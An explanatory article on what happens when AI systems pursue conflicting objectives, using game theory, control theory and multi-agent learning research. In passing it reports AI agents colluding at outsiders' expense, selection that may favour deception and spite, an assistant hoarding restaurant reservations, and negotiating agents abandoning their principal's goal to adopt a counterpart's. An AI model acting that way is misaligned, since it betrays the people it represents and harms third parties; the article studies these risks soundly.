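# Conflicting objectives across AI systems: when opposed goals settle, cancel out or escalate

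## What conflict between AI systems' objectives means

Two AI systems have conflicting objectives when one can fully succeed only if the other falls short. Suppose a hotel has one room left for Friday night. Ana tells her AI assistant to book it, and Ben, who has never met her, tells his assistant to book the same room. One assistant will fail even though both work correctly and each pursues the objective given by its principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts.

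Before that, both assistants might send an ordinary request and let the booking site give the room to whichever arrives first. They might also pay for priority, place provisional holds to block each other, strike a deal, or keep trying until one gives up. AI systems now act for different people on the same code, prices, medical bills and computer networks, so similar conflicts arise with much more at stake than a hotel room. Researchers usually study them using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

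### Where the opposition comes from

The conflict in Ana and Ben's case arises because the AI systems have separate principals and a resource is scarce. Making the systems more obedient would change neither. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that aligning AI agents with the people who deploy them cannot prevent conflict if those people's interests diverge. Most work on AI safety is about whether a single system does what its owner intends, and this problem would remain even if that work succeeded completely.

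Two systems that serve the same principal can still conflict if their instructions are incompatible. A hotel manager might tell one system to fill every room and another to keep the average nightly price above a floor. On a quiet Tuesday, the occupancy system cuts the price and the pricing system restores it, although the manager wanted both things in moderation and didn't intend a conflict. Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that failures between systems can occur even when no designer meant them to conflict. In his account, each system optimises a metric that only approximates its goal, using a simplified model of its surroundings in which the other system's behaviour often counts as noise.

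Training can also set two systems against each other, often by design. In self-play, a model improves by competing against copies of itself. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes SPIRAL, a framework in which two language-model agents play zero-sum language games, so that whatever one wins the other loses, while training continually updates the model on the results. Developers can also create opposition less deliberately when they keep or discard systems based on their relative performance. Hammond and colleagues warn that such selection could favour aggression, deception and spite, much as evolution plausibly did in humans.

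### Common interest, mixed motives and zero-sum

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) classifies interactions by how the participants' payoffs are related. Under pure common interest, whatever raises one agent's payoff also raises the others'. Under pure conflicting interest, a gain for one agent always comes with a loss for the other, and the interaction is zero-sum if the loss equals the gain. Interactions between these extremes are mixed-motive, meaning that the agents' interests partly conflict and partly coincide.

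Agents can want the same thing without having a common interest. Hammond and colleagues reserve that term for agents with identical preferences over outcomes, like teammates who win a prize together or not at all. Ana's and Ben's assistants have objectives of the same form ("get the room for my principal"), but they rank the outcomes in opposite order.

Is the hotel room zero-sum, then? If only the identity of the guest counts, yes. Once money counts as well, Ana and Ben share an interest in not running up costs, and the interaction becomes mixed-motive. So the classification depends on what the objectives include. An assistant whose instructions mention the room and leave out the price faces a purer conflict than its principal does, and it has no reason to economise on the fight. Hao and colleagues write a mixed-motive agent's payoff as

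$$u_i = \alpha_i v_i^{\text{self}} + (1-\alpha_i)\, v^{\text{col}},$$

where $v_i^{\text{self}}$ is the agent's private payoff, $v^{\text{col}}$ is a payoff the group shares, and $\alpha_i$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the private part. The formula records how selfish an agent is. Whether its private payoff clashes with anyone else's is a separate question.

Purely conflicting interests seem to be rare. If two players have two options each and only rank the four outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* finds some common interest in the overwhelming majority. With three players, some pair usually has a reason to cooperate, if only against the third. This count of possible games says little about how often each kind occurs in the world, and on that question the paper states only a belief. In its citation survey, around 10–15% of multi-agent citations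 in machine-learning papers were to work on conflicting interests, compared with 2% in economics papers. Such work is attractive partly because an equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game guarantees a certain payoff whatever the opponent does, a guarantee that mixed-motive games don't offer.

### An equilibrium that both sides would rather leave

In the hotel example, the room is worth 100 to each principal. Each assistant can send an ordinary request or pay a non-refundable 30 for priority. A priority request beats an ordinary one, and if both assistants make the same choice, each has an even chance of getting the room. Each cell gives Ana's average payoff, then Ben's.

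| | Ben's assistant sends an ordinary request | Ben's assistant pays for priority |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana's assistant sends an ordinary request** | 50, 50 | 0, 70 |
| **Ana's assistant pays for priority** | 70, 0 | 20, 20 |

If Ben's assistant sends an ordinary request, Ana's assistant gets her 70 by paying and 50 otherwise. If Ben's assistant pays, Ana's gets her 20 by paying and 0 otherwise. Ana's assistant therefore does better by paying in both cases. The same holds for Ben's assistant, so both pay and each principal ends up with 20, although each would have had 50 if neither assistant had paid.

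The lower-right cell is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no participant gains by changing its own alone. In symbols, for every player $i$ and every alternative strategy $\sigma_i$,

$$U_i(\sigma_i^*, \sigma_{-i}^*) \ge U_i(\sigma_i, \sigma_{-i}^*),$$

where $U_i$ is the player's expected payoff, the stars mark the equilibrium strategies and $\sigma_{-i}^*$ stands for what everyone else does. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, built the idea for participants who act independently, without collaboration or communication. Mutual restraint fails the test, since either assistant could move from 50 to 70 by paying.

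Game theorists call any game with this ordering of payoffs a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects who must each decide whether to confess. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied it at the RAND Corporation in 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), they seem to have regarded it as a counterexample to the view that Nash equilibria are the natural solutions of games. They had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row, and the players did not defect every time.

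Nash replied that repetition changes the game. Suppose that after every booking there is a probability $\delta$ that the same two assistants will compete again, and that each sends ordinary requests until the other pays for priority, then always pays for it. If both keep sending ordinary requests, each gets $50/(1-\delta)$ in total. An assistant that pays first gets 70 once and 20 in every later round, or $70 + 20\delta/(1-\delta)$. Restraint is at least as good when $\delta \ge 0.4$, so with at least a 40% chance of meeting again, cooperation is an equilibrium, though permanent fighting remains one too. The same threat of retaliation that spares Ana and Ben a pointless fee can also help sellers keep prices above the competitive level without any explicit agreement, which economists call tacit collusion.

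### Four meanings of "stable"

People use at least four criteria to judge whether an interaction between AI systems is stable, and an interaction can meet one of them while failing the rest.

In Nash's sense, an outcome is stable if no party can gain by changing its strategy alone. When both assistants pay for priority, the outcome is stable in this sense. This definition covers only changes by one party at a time, so an outcome can be stable even if all the parties would move away from it together.

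A process is dynamically stable if it returns to its resting point after a small disturbance. The two-option game is stable in this sense. If a glitch makes one assistant send an ordinary request, paying for priority is still its better move next time, whatever the other does. This changes if there is a third option, a hotel down the road that always has space and is worth 30. The best reply to an ordinary request is still to pay for priority. But the best reply to priority is now the other hotel (30 against 20), and once the rival has gone there, the best reply is an ordinary request, which gets the room for nothing extra and yields 100. Two assistants that each reply to the other's last move will go round this loop from any starting point. An equilibrium still exists, in which each assistant pays for priority 80% of the time, goes down the road 20% of the time and averages 30, but their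 replies never bring them to it.

Replying to the last move is a crude rule, and a better rule might settle, but *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) proves that in some games every process of adjustment, in continuous or discrete time, must have long-run behaviour that is not a Nash equilibrium, even approximately. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) traces this impossibility to degenerate games, and almost all games are non-degenerate. The more practical difficulty is that in seven decades nobody has found a learning rule with easily computed steps that reaches equilibrium in all games from all starting points. An analyst who has found the equilibrium of a game between AI systems therefore still has to ask whether the way those systems learn will lead them to it.

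Observers also call a situation stable when the visible result stays the same, which can badly mislead them. Suppose the booking site sells further levels of priority, and both assistants raise their spending together from 30 to 40 to 50. Ana and Ben still each get the room half the time, so the booking records show nothing unusual, but the average payoff to each principal falls from 20 to 10 to zero. Economists would call this a contest, in which rivals spend resources they cannot recover. Rivals can also escalate in skill. Hammond and colleagues describe agents that exploit each other's weaknesses and so force each other to fix them, a process that can keep generating new strategies with no obvious end. Telling a truce from an arms race therefore requires measuring what both sides put in.

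Finally, people may mean that the principals and outsiders can accept the result. The equilibrium test covers only the players. In the hotel example, the booking site collects 60 when both assistants pay, so it gains most from the outcome that is worst for the two guests together. Whether the 60 is waste or a transfer depends on whose interests one counts. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. This may delight the user, but other diners find no tables and the restaurants bear the cost of the empty ones.

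### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify failures between AI systems by how much the systems' objectives overlap and whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination is failure among agents that share a clear objective. Drivers who all want to avoid a crash, for example, can still crash if some keep left and others keep right. Conflict, in this taxonomy, is any outcome of a mixed-motive interaction that lies off the Pareto frontier, meaning that someone could be better off with nobody worse off. Collusion is unwanted cooperation that usually harms a third party, with markets as the standard setting.

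Hammond and colleagues' definition of conflict is broader than everyday usage because it includes the exhaustion of a shared fishery as well as warfare, and narrower because it excludes zero-sum interactions, where nobody can gain without someone else losing. If Ana's and Ben's assistants both pay for priority, that is conflict, because both principals would have done better if neither had paid. If both send ordinary requests and Ben loses, there is no conflict by this definition, even though the objectives were opposed from the start and Ben has nowhere to sleep. Conflict in this sense is therefore only one possible result of conflicting objectives.

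Collusion depends on a judgement about who ought to compete. If the two assistants agree never to buy priority, Ana and Ben will call that sensible, and the booking site may call it a cartel. The law usually separates explicit collusion, which involves communication, from tacit collusion, which does not. Hammond and colleagues doubt that this distinction will work for agents whose communication may look nothing like ours. They also expect miscoordination to decrease as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning, but conflict and collusion may get worse, because more capable agents pursue the same clashing or unwelcome objectives more effectively.

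The taxonomy adds seven risk factors that can cause these failures, including private information, selection pressures and feedback loops in which agents adapt to one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation introduced the taxonomy in its *New Report* in February 2025 and wrote that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes another scheme, by Bisconti and colleagues, that sorts collective risks by scale (micro, meso and macro) and stresses that a group can fail even if every member follows its own local rules. Sorting by incentives is more useful for studying what opposed objectives lead to, but it does not follow an interaction through time, and two conflicts with the same payoffs can develop very differently.

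### Five outcomes

The systems' behavior can lead to one of five outcomes, which can be used to compare settings as different as fuel prices and software attacks.

| Outcome | What happens | In the hotel example |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise | The result settles between the two objectives without any deal | Over many weekends each principal gets about half the nights |
| Cycling | The systems keep passing through the same states | The assistants rotate between ordinary requests, priority and the other hotel |
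| Escalation | Each side's effort or aggression raises the other's | Priority payments climb from 30 to 40 to 50 |
| Agreement | The systems coordinate, openly or tacitly, perhaps at an outsider's expense | Both assistants stop buying priority |
| Dominance | One side gets its way and the other yields or loses its influence | Ben's assistant has a faster connection and always books before Ana's |

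An interaction can fit more than one row. The rising priority payments count as escalation if we look at what the assistants spend, and as compromise if we look at who sleeps in the room. If Ana's budget runs out before Ben's, the same rivalry ends in dominance.

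## Two agents adjusting one result towards different targets

Two agents that take turns revising one number towards different targets can end up with a number between those targets without bargaining. *Convergence Dynamics of Agent-to-Agent Interactions with Misaligned Objectives* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and Earle, 2025) analyses a version simple enough to solve on paper. Agent W revises a shared estimate, agent U revises the result, and they keep alternating, with each agent's target fixed throughout.

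The estimate in their model is a list of weights for a linear regression, a formula that predicts an output by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results. Each agent's prompt contains its own examples of inputs and outputs, and the weights that best fit W's examples differ from the ones that best fit U's. On its turn, an agent takes one step of gradient descent, which means that it moves the weights a short way in the direction that reduces its own prediction error fastest. The assumption rests on earlier proofs that a very small transformer (the kind of neural network behind current language models) can learn to take such steps using only the examples in its prompt. The rule is

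$$w_{t+1} = u_t - \eta S_W (u_t - w^*)$$

$$u_{t+1} = w_{t+1} - \eta S_U (w_{t+1} - u^*)$$

Here $t$ counts the rounds, $u_t$ is the estimate as U last left it, and $w_{t+1}$ is the estimate after W's next move. The agents' targets are $w^*$ and $u^*$. Both agents use the same small positive step size $\eta$. The matrices $S_W$ and $S_U$ describe how hard each agent pulls in each direction. They are computed from the agents' examples, with $S_W = X_W^\top X_W / n$, where $X_W$ is the table of W's $n$ example inputs. An agent pulls hard in directions along which its example inputs are large. If the estimate is a single number, $S_W$ and $S_U$ are positive numbers, the agents' strengths, and each move by W removes a fraction $\eta S_W$ of the distance to its target.

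### Where the estimate settles

Suppose W has target 0 and strength 3, U has target 10 and strength 1, and the step size is 0.1. W covers 30% of the distance to 0 on each turn, and U covers 10% of the distance to 10. If the estimate starts at 5, W moves it to 3.5 and U moves it back to 4.15. A round later the values are about 2.9 and 3.6. Eventually W moves the estimate from 2.70 to 1.89 on every turn and U moves it back to 2.70. With a step size of 0.01 the two values are 2.44 and 2.52, and as the steps shrink further both approach 2.5. An estimate of 2.5 is 2.5 away from W's target and 7.5 away from U's.

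At 2.5 the two pulls are equal, since 3 × 2.5 = 1 × 7.5. In one dimension the resting point is the average of the targets, weighted by strength:

$$x_\infty = \frac{S_W w^* + S_U u^*}{S_W + S_U}.$$

A single agent that had to minimise the sum of both agents' losses, $3x^2 + (10-x)^2$, would choose the same 2.5.

For estimates with many weights, Cosentino and colleagues prove that, as the steps become small,

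$$\|w_\infty - w^*\|^2 = \Delta^\top S_U S^{-2} S_U \Delta, \qquad \|u_\infty - u^*\|^2 = \Delta^\top S_W S^{-2} S_W \Delta,$$

where $\Delta = u^* - w^*$ is the gap between the targets, $S = S_W + S_U$, and $w_\infty$ and $u_\infty$ are the estimates after W's and U's turns once the process has settled. If the two matrices share the same principal directions, this splits into a separate tug-of-war in each direction $i$:

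$$\|w_\infty - w^*\|^2 = \sum_i \left(\frac{\lambda_{u,i}}{\lambda_{w,i} + \lambda_{u,i}}\right)^2 \Delta_i^2.$$

The $\lambda$s are the agents' strengths in direction $i$, and $\Delta_i$ is the gap in that direction. For U's error, the numerator has $\lambda_{w,i}$ instead. Each agent therefore loses most where the other is stronger. By Cosentino and colleagues' formula, the two agents have identical errors if each pulls equally hard in all directions and both are equally strong. Their remark on identical errors gives only the first condition, but the errors of 2.5 and 7.5 show that the second is also needed.

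Splitting the conflict by direction can benefit both sides. Suppose there are two weights, the targets differ by 10 in each, and W's strengths are 3 and 1 while U's are 1 and 3. W then misses its target by 2.5 on the first weight and 7.5 on the second, and U does the reverse. Each agent's loss is the sum of its squared errors, each multiplied by the agent's strength on that weight, so both have a loss of 75. If they had split both differences down the middle, each would have had a loss of 100. As long as strength tracks importance, each side gives way on what matters less to it. But the strengths come from whatever examples happen to be in the prompts, and if those don't reflect what the principals care about, the weighting is arbitrary.

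The resting point is dynamically stable as long as the targets stay fixed. In the one-number example with a step size of 0.1, a disturbance shrinks by 37% each round, and Cosentino and colleagues prove that the process settles at a unique point whenever the step size is below 2 divided by the largest strength of either agent. However, the principals who set the targets have a reason to escalate. If U's principal wants 10, it can give U a target of 40, which brings the weighted average to exactly 10. W's principal can restore 0 by changing W's target to about −13, after which U needs 80, then W needs about −27, and U needs 120. No pair of stated targets is a Nash equilibrium, because whichever principal is disappointed can always gain by exaggerating more.

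### When one agent reaches its target

With very small steps, U can reach its target exactly only if W exerts no pull along the gap. With larger steps, U can succeed completely even against an opponent that keeps pulling. Cosentino and colleagues prove that this happens if and only if

$$(I - \eta S_U) S_W \Delta = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad (I - \eta S_W)\Delta \neq 0,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. $S_W \Delta$ is W's pull when the estimate sits at U's target. The left-hand condition means that U's next turn cancels the whole effect of that pull. The right-hand condition means that W cannot cover the entire gap in one turn itself.

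In the one-number case, U moves the estimate all the way to 10 on every turn, while W still moves it only 30% of the way to 0. The estimate is 7 after W's turn and 10 after U's. The model measures each agent's error just after its own turn, so U counts as having reached its target even though the estimate was 7 just before U moved. If both agents could cover the whole distance, the estimate would keep alternating between 0 and 10. U's advantage shrinks gradually as it cancels less of W's pull, because U's error is at most proportional to the part it fails to cancel.

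All this depends on fixed targets. Cosentino and colleagues also let U pick a new target each turn to help W. U can infer W's target from W's moves. If W removes 30% of the distance to its target on each turn, and it has just moved the estimate from 5 to 3.5, its target must be 0. U can then put the estimate exactly on W's target in one turn. An opponent could infer W's target in the same way.

### Tests with trained agents and GPT-5-mini

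To test the formulas, Cosentino and colleagues trained small one-layer networks alone on 100 synthetic regression problems, each with ten weights and twenty examples, then paired them without further training. Neither agent reached zero error when the targets were almost aligned (about 6 degrees apart), perpendicular, or almost opposite (about 174 degrees), and the errors levelled off where the formula predicted. Over 1,000 interactions, errors were larger at wider angles. They grew more slowly than one might expect, since two targets of equal length pointing in opposite directions are only about 1.4 times as far apart as two perpendicular ones.

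In the asymmetric case, with results averaged over 100 runs for each of three arrangements of the targets, the favoured agent's error fell to nearly zero while the other agent's levelled off well above zero. GPT-5-mini, a small commercial language model from OpenAI, produced the same pattern.

That result is weaker evidence about language models than it sounds. GPT-5-mini was given the gradient formula and all the numbers in its prompt, and returned the answer as a list, which a separate program used to take the step. The test shows that the model can do the arithmetic, but the algebra had already determined where correct arithmetic would lead. It doesn't show whether two language models revising a contract for opposing clients would each move the text in proportion to how far it is from what their client wants. Cosentino and colleagues say that their results do not directly explain how language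 models work together on open-ended reasoning, writing or code.

Language models may not keep their targets. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025), in *Echoing*, ran more than 2,500 conversations between agents with different goals, such as a customer's agent and a hotel's agent arranging a booking. In 5% to 70% of completed conversations, depending on the model and the setting, one agent dropped its role and took on its partner's. The average for reasoning models was 32.8%, and more reasoning effort didn't lower it. The change typically came after seven or more turns, and customers' agents did this more often than sellers' agents. A language model classified the conversations, and its labels matched those of human reviewers on 91% of a sample of 150. About 93% of all conversations ended in a completed deal, so counting deals would have missed the problem. An agent that takes on its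 partner's role has in effect adopted its partner's target, so the result may look like a compromise between two objectives when only one of them still has an agent working for it.

### Two thermostats in one room

At the resting point of the one-number example, W subtracts 0.81 from the estimate every round and U adds 0.81 back. These adjustments continue indefinitely but stay the same size, because each agent's adjustment depends only on how far the estimate currently is from that agent's target. Many control systems instead push harder the longer they miss their target. Engineers call this integral action because the output adds up past errors, and they use it because a controller without it can settle short of its target. An AI agent instructed to keep trying until it succeeds would behave similarly if it tried something stronger after each failure.

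Put two such controllers in one room. One runs a heater and aims for 24 degrees, and the other runs a cooler and aims for 20. Each raises its output in proportion to its error:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = k(24 - T), \qquad \frac{dc}{dt} = k(T - 20).$$

Here $h$ is the heating power, $c$ the cooling power and $T$ the room's temperature. The gain $k$, equal for both, is the rate at which a controller raises its output for each degree of error. Subtracting one equation from the other, and then adding them, gives

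$$\frac{d(h-c)}{dt} = 2k(22 - T), \qquad \frac{d(h+c)}{dt} = 4k.$$

The difference $h - c$ determines whether the room warms or cools. It rises below 22 degrees and falls above 22, so the room settles at 22, with heat leaking through the walls damping any swings. The sum $h + c$ is the total effort. Temperature does not appear in its equation, so while both machines run below their limits, total effort grows at a constant rate equal to the gain times the four-degree gap between the targets.

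Suppose the room starts at 22 degrees, the same temperature as its surroundings, with both machines at zero output. The room loses half a kilowatt for each degree it is warmer than its surroundings. Each controller adds 0.1 kilowatts a minute to its machine's output for each degree of error. The cooler can reach 4 kilowatts and the heater 6.

| | Heating (kW) | Cooling (kW) | Room (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
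| Start | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| After 10 minutes | 2 | 2 | 22 |
| After 20 minutes | 4 | 4, its limit | 22 |
| Once settled | 5 | 4 | 24 |

For the first twenty minutes, the room's temperature is the same as it would be with both machines off. Then the cooler reaches its maximum output while the heater's output keeps rising, so the heater, which has capacity to spare, gets the room to its target of 24 degrees. The heater alone could have held that temperature with 1 kilowatt. The other 4 kilowatts of heating only offset 4 kilowatts of cooling. The spare capacity also has to be large enough. With a limit of 4.5 kilowatts, the heater would have warmed the room only to 23 degrees.

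Opposed objectives can therefore cancel in the result while escalating in effort. With unequal gains, the room rests at the average of 24 and 20 weighted by gain, which is the same formula as for the two regression agents. While that lasts, each side's effort grows at the rate

$$\frac{k_h k_c}{k_h + k_c} \times 4,$$

where $k_h$ and $k_c$ are the gains of the heater's and cooler's controllers. A principal who installs a more responsive controller moves the result closer to its own target, but also makes both sides' effort rise faster, and mutual effort of this kind can become a large cost in itself, for instance when hospitals and insurers use AI to contest the same bills.

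William Powers, who built a theory of psychology on control systems, described the general pattern in a 1973 book. *Powers on Conflict in Control Systems* (2013) quotes passages in which he defines conflict as an encounter between two systems that try to hold the same quantity at different levels, so that one can correct its error only if the other experiences error. He adds that "the higher the quality of the control system, the more violent and disabling" the conflict becomes. The thermostats support the point about violence, since their effort rises in proportion to gain.

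Powers, writing about people with incompatible goals, thought the worst harm of conflict was that it takes the opposed systems out of action. The same happens in the room if each machine has a limit of 4 kilowatts, because they cancel exactly once both reach it. The room then follows its surroundings, cooling to 21 degrees if they cool to 21 and warming to 23 if they warm to 23. Nothing controls the temperature between 20 and 24 degrees, even though the machines are running at a combined 8 kilowatts.

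Controllers can act on the same variables without conflict. Powers (2003), in *PCT and Engineering Control Theory*, describes a program in which every control system affects all of the same variables and each still holds its own target. For example, one controller might hold the average temperature of two rooms at 22 degrees while another holds the difference between them at 2. Both act on both rooms, and both succeed when the rooms are at 23 and 21. The heater and cooler also avoid conflict if their original targets are swapped. If the heater aims for 20 and the cooler for 24, neither needs to run between those temperatures.

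### Simultaneous heating and cooling in real buildings

Building engineers know the problem well, although much of the evidence comes from practitioners' guides and case studies. BetterBricks' energy-saving guide, *Common Opportunities* (2017), lists simultaneous heating and cooling among the five most frequent problem areas in building operation. Some of it is legitimate because, as *Thermal Zoning For HVAC Design* points out, one side of a building often needs heat in spring and autumn while another needs cooling. An engineer therefore has to check whether the machines are working on the same air before concluding that they conflict.

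EDSL, a building-software company, found two main causes in the logged data of one building. The first was that the local heating and cooling units were set to hold the temperature to within about one degree, with a deadband (the range in which neither heating nor cooling runs) of only half a degree, and their controls weren't good enough for that. The units kept overshooting the target and correcting, and the building's contractors proposed a wider deadband. The second cause was that neighbouring spaces had different target temperatures and their air mixed.

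In that building the opposing units were next to each other, but central equipment can spread the waste much further. UC Davis' *Thermostat Wars* explains that when one zone has a very low target, the central air handler has to send cool air to every zone, and the others then reheat it. Everyone may get the temperature they asked for, with the waste appearing only in the building's energy use.

Researchers who study one controller alone can miss this problem. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026) examines 80 papers on field trials in commercial buildings. In 46 of them, the researchers controlled only part of a building, and none explicitly accounted for heat that moved to or from adjacent zones. A new controller can look efficient in such a trial because equipment in adjacent zones is providing some of the heating or cooling.

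Controllers can fight even when they share a target. If both thermostats aim for 22 but the heater's sensor reads a tenth of a degree lower than the cooler's, their targets are in effect a tenth of a degree apart, and total effort grows at a fortieth of the earlier rate. The textbook *PID Controllers, 2nd Edition* warns of difficulties when several controllers with integral action drive the same load, such as two motors turning one shaft, and finds that more motors make them worse. Its remedy is for a single controller to add up the errors and distribute its output among the motors, whose own controllers use only proportional action. Process plants often use a related arrangement called split-range control, in which one controller operates two devices over different parts of its range. According to the trade magazine Control Global, this always leaves one of the two fully open or fully closed,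 which is a drawback in a refinery but would prevent a heater and a cooler from fighting.

*Elements of a cybernetic epistemology* analyses two controllers acting on one system and concludes that they can relate in only three ways: conflict, hierarchy and cooperation. The textbook's remedy is a hierarchy, which a building's owner can impose. Two principals with separate agents have no common owner to impose one, and each would want its own agent to be in charge.

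## Two learners with exactly opposite payoffs

The two regression agents settled because each had a fixed target and pulled the estimate less as it neared that target. Learners with exactly opposite payoffs have no fixed targets, because each one's best move depends on what the other is currently doing. Their game still has an equilibrium, but they can circle it forever or move steadily away from it.

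The standard example is matching pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails at the same time. One player, the matcher, wins 1 from the other if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. No pair of fixed choices is a Nash equilibrium, because the loser would always have won by switching. In the only equilibrium, both players choose at random, with equal probability of heads and tails. Against such an opponent, heads and tails both earn zero on average, so neither player can gain by changing strategy.

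Players who reply to each other's last move never find this equilibrium. They go round in a loop, as Ana's and Ben's assistants did once they had a third option. Learners that shift their probabilities only slightly each round might seem likely to do better.

### One learner lowers xy and the other raises it

Let $y$ measure how strongly the matcher leans towards heads, from −1 (always tails) through 0 (half and half) to 1 (always heads), and let $x$ measure the same for the other player. The matcher's average payoff is then $xy$, and the other player's is $-xy$. If $x$ and $y$ can be any real numbers, this becomes about the simplest continuous zero-sum game. One learner changes $x$ to lower $xy$, the other changes $y$ to raise it, and the equilibrium is at $x = y = 0$.

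Suppose both take a gradient step of size $h$ at the same time:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - h y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + h x_t.$$

Squaring both equations and adding them makes the terms in $xy$ cancel, which leaves

$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = (1 + h^2)(x_t^2 + y_t^2).$$

Every step therefore multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by $1 + h^2$. At $h = 0.1$, the distance grows by about 0.5% a step and doubles in about 139 steps. The learners also circle the equilibrium, and each lap takes about 63 steps and ends 37% farther out than it began. A smaller step size slows the growth but doesn't stop it. At $h = 0.01$, the distance doubles in about 13,900 steps. In matching pennies, the spiral would continue until both players were swinging between nearly always playing heads and nearly always playing tails.

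Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019) explain this geometrically in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*. If the learners adjusted continuously, they would move around a circle. A step of any fixed length follows the tangent, the straight line that just touches the circle, so it always ends outside the circle.

### Changes that stop the spiral

The simplest change is to take turns. If the second learner updates using the new $x$, the quantity $x^2 + y^2 - hxy$ is the same after every round. For any step size below 2, this keeps the learners on a fixed ellipse, so they still never reach the equilibrium. At $h = 0.1$, the farthest point of the ellipse is only about 5% farther from equilibrium than the nearest. Bailey and colleagues prove a general version of this result and show that a learner that takes turns this way has bounded regret, meaning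 that its total shortfall against any fixed strategy never exceeds a certain limit, whatever the opponent does.

Optimistic steps do get there. Each learner uses the opponent's last two positions:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - 2h y_t + h y_{t-1}, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + 2h x_t - h x_{t-1}.$$

The first learner in effect responds to $y_t + (y_t - y_{t-1})$, which is where $y$ will be next if it repeats its last change. With $h = 0.1$, the distance from equilibrium now halves about every 137 steps. *Interaction Matters* (2018) proves that this exponential convergence holds in a class of games with payoffs like $xy$. But according to *Tight Regret Upper and Lower Bounds for Optimistic Hedge* (2025), a widely studied optimistic method for choosing among a list of options converges in actual play only under certain conditions, even in zero-sum games.

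Penalizing extreme positions also works. Suppose we subtract $\tfrac{c}{2}x^2$ from one learner's payoff and $\tfrac{c}{2}y^2$ from the other's. Simultaneous steps then multiply the squared distance by $(1 - hc)^2 + h^2$, which is below 1 whenever $h < 2c/(1 + c^2)$. With $h$ and $c$ both at 0.1, the distance halves about every 139 steps. The penalty has to depend on position, because penalizing the length of each step would only shorten the steps, and short steps still spiral outwards.

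The cost changes the game as well as the learning. Both sides now gain from keeping $x$ and $y$ small, so their interests are no longer exactly opposed. The cost can also move the resting point. If the original equilibrium were at $x = 1$, $y = 0$ and the cost were still lowest at zero, the learners would settle at about $x = 0.99$, $y = -0.10$.

### Why the average settles when play does not

The circling also occurs under learning rules other than gradient steps. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies a large family of rules called "follow the regularised leader". Each player adds up what every option would have earned so far and plays the mix with the highest total after subtracting a penalty, which stops the mix from jumping to a single option. The penalty applies once to the running total, so it doesn't bring the players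 to rest as a penalty in every round would.

They prove that if two such players adjust continuously in a zero-sum game where some equilibrium uses every option, as in matching pennies, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. The proof combines two facts about the running totals. A cloud of starting points keeps its volume as it moves, so the paths can't all converge to a single point. One quantity, which plays the role of the squared distance in the $xy$ game, never changes, so the differences between the totals stay within limits. Henri Poincaré showed in 1890 that almost every path returns in this way when a motion has both properties. The result holds even if the players use different penalties.

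If no equilibrium uses every option, the players gradually abandon the options that no equilibrium uses and then circle among the rest. They settle only if the game has only one equilibrium, and in it each player makes one fixed choice.

Yet the average of their play does approach equilibrium, and the $xy$ game shows why. Every update subtracts $h$ times the current $y$ from $x$, so after $T$ rounds

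$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} y_t = \frac{x_0 - x_T}{hT}.$$

When the learners take turns, $(x, y)$ stays on its ellipse, so the numerator stays bounded while the denominator keeps growing. If they start at $x = 1$, $y = 0$ with $h = 0.1$, the average of $y$ after 1,000 rounds is within about 0.02 of zero, although $y$ may be anywhere between about −1 and 1 on any particular round. With simultaneous steps, the swings in $x$ grow without limit, and even the average does not settle.

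A learner can have a good average and still be easy to exploit. A matcher that shows heads for fifty rounds and then tails for fifty has a perfect average, but an opponent that notices the pattern can win nearly every round. A good average over training has a similar limitation, because a developer usually deploys the latest version of a model rather than one chosen at random from all the versions that training produced, and the latest version may be at a bad point in the cycle.

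In the worst case, actual play also converges more slowly than average play if players learn only from the payoffs of the options they try. *The Harder Path* (2026) proves that the worst-case error in actual play after $T$ rounds can't shrink faster than $T^{-1/4}$, while the error in average play can shrink as $T^{-1/2}$. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes about 100 times as many rounds for average play and at least 10,000 times as many for actual play. Intuitively, a player has less to learn from as the opponent nears equilibrium. As the other player in matching pennies approaches playing heads half the time, the difference between what heads and tails earn shrinks towards zero, so the matcher has a weaker signal of which way to move.

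### Generative adversarial networks

In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the generative adversarial network (GAN), a widely used method of generating images that is based on a game of this kind. A GAN consists of a generator, which turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator, which estimates whether an image is real or generated. Training rewards the discriminator for classifying images correctly and the generator for causing it to misclassify them. At the ideal equilibrium, generated images resemble real ones so closely that the discriminator does no better than chance.

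GANs were hard to train, and theorists traced part of the trouble to the dynamics of the $xy$ game. *Training GANs with Optimism* (2017) proves that plain gradient steps diverge in that game and applies optimistic steps to GANs as a remedy. Another remedy is the extragradient method, in which each learner takes a trial step, computes its gradient there, and uses that gradient to step from its original position. Negative momentum reverses part of the previous step. Bailey and colleagues describe all these methods as turning the step towards the equilibrium. They also note that turn-taking was already common in training neural networks, because it saves the memory needed to store the opponent's old version.

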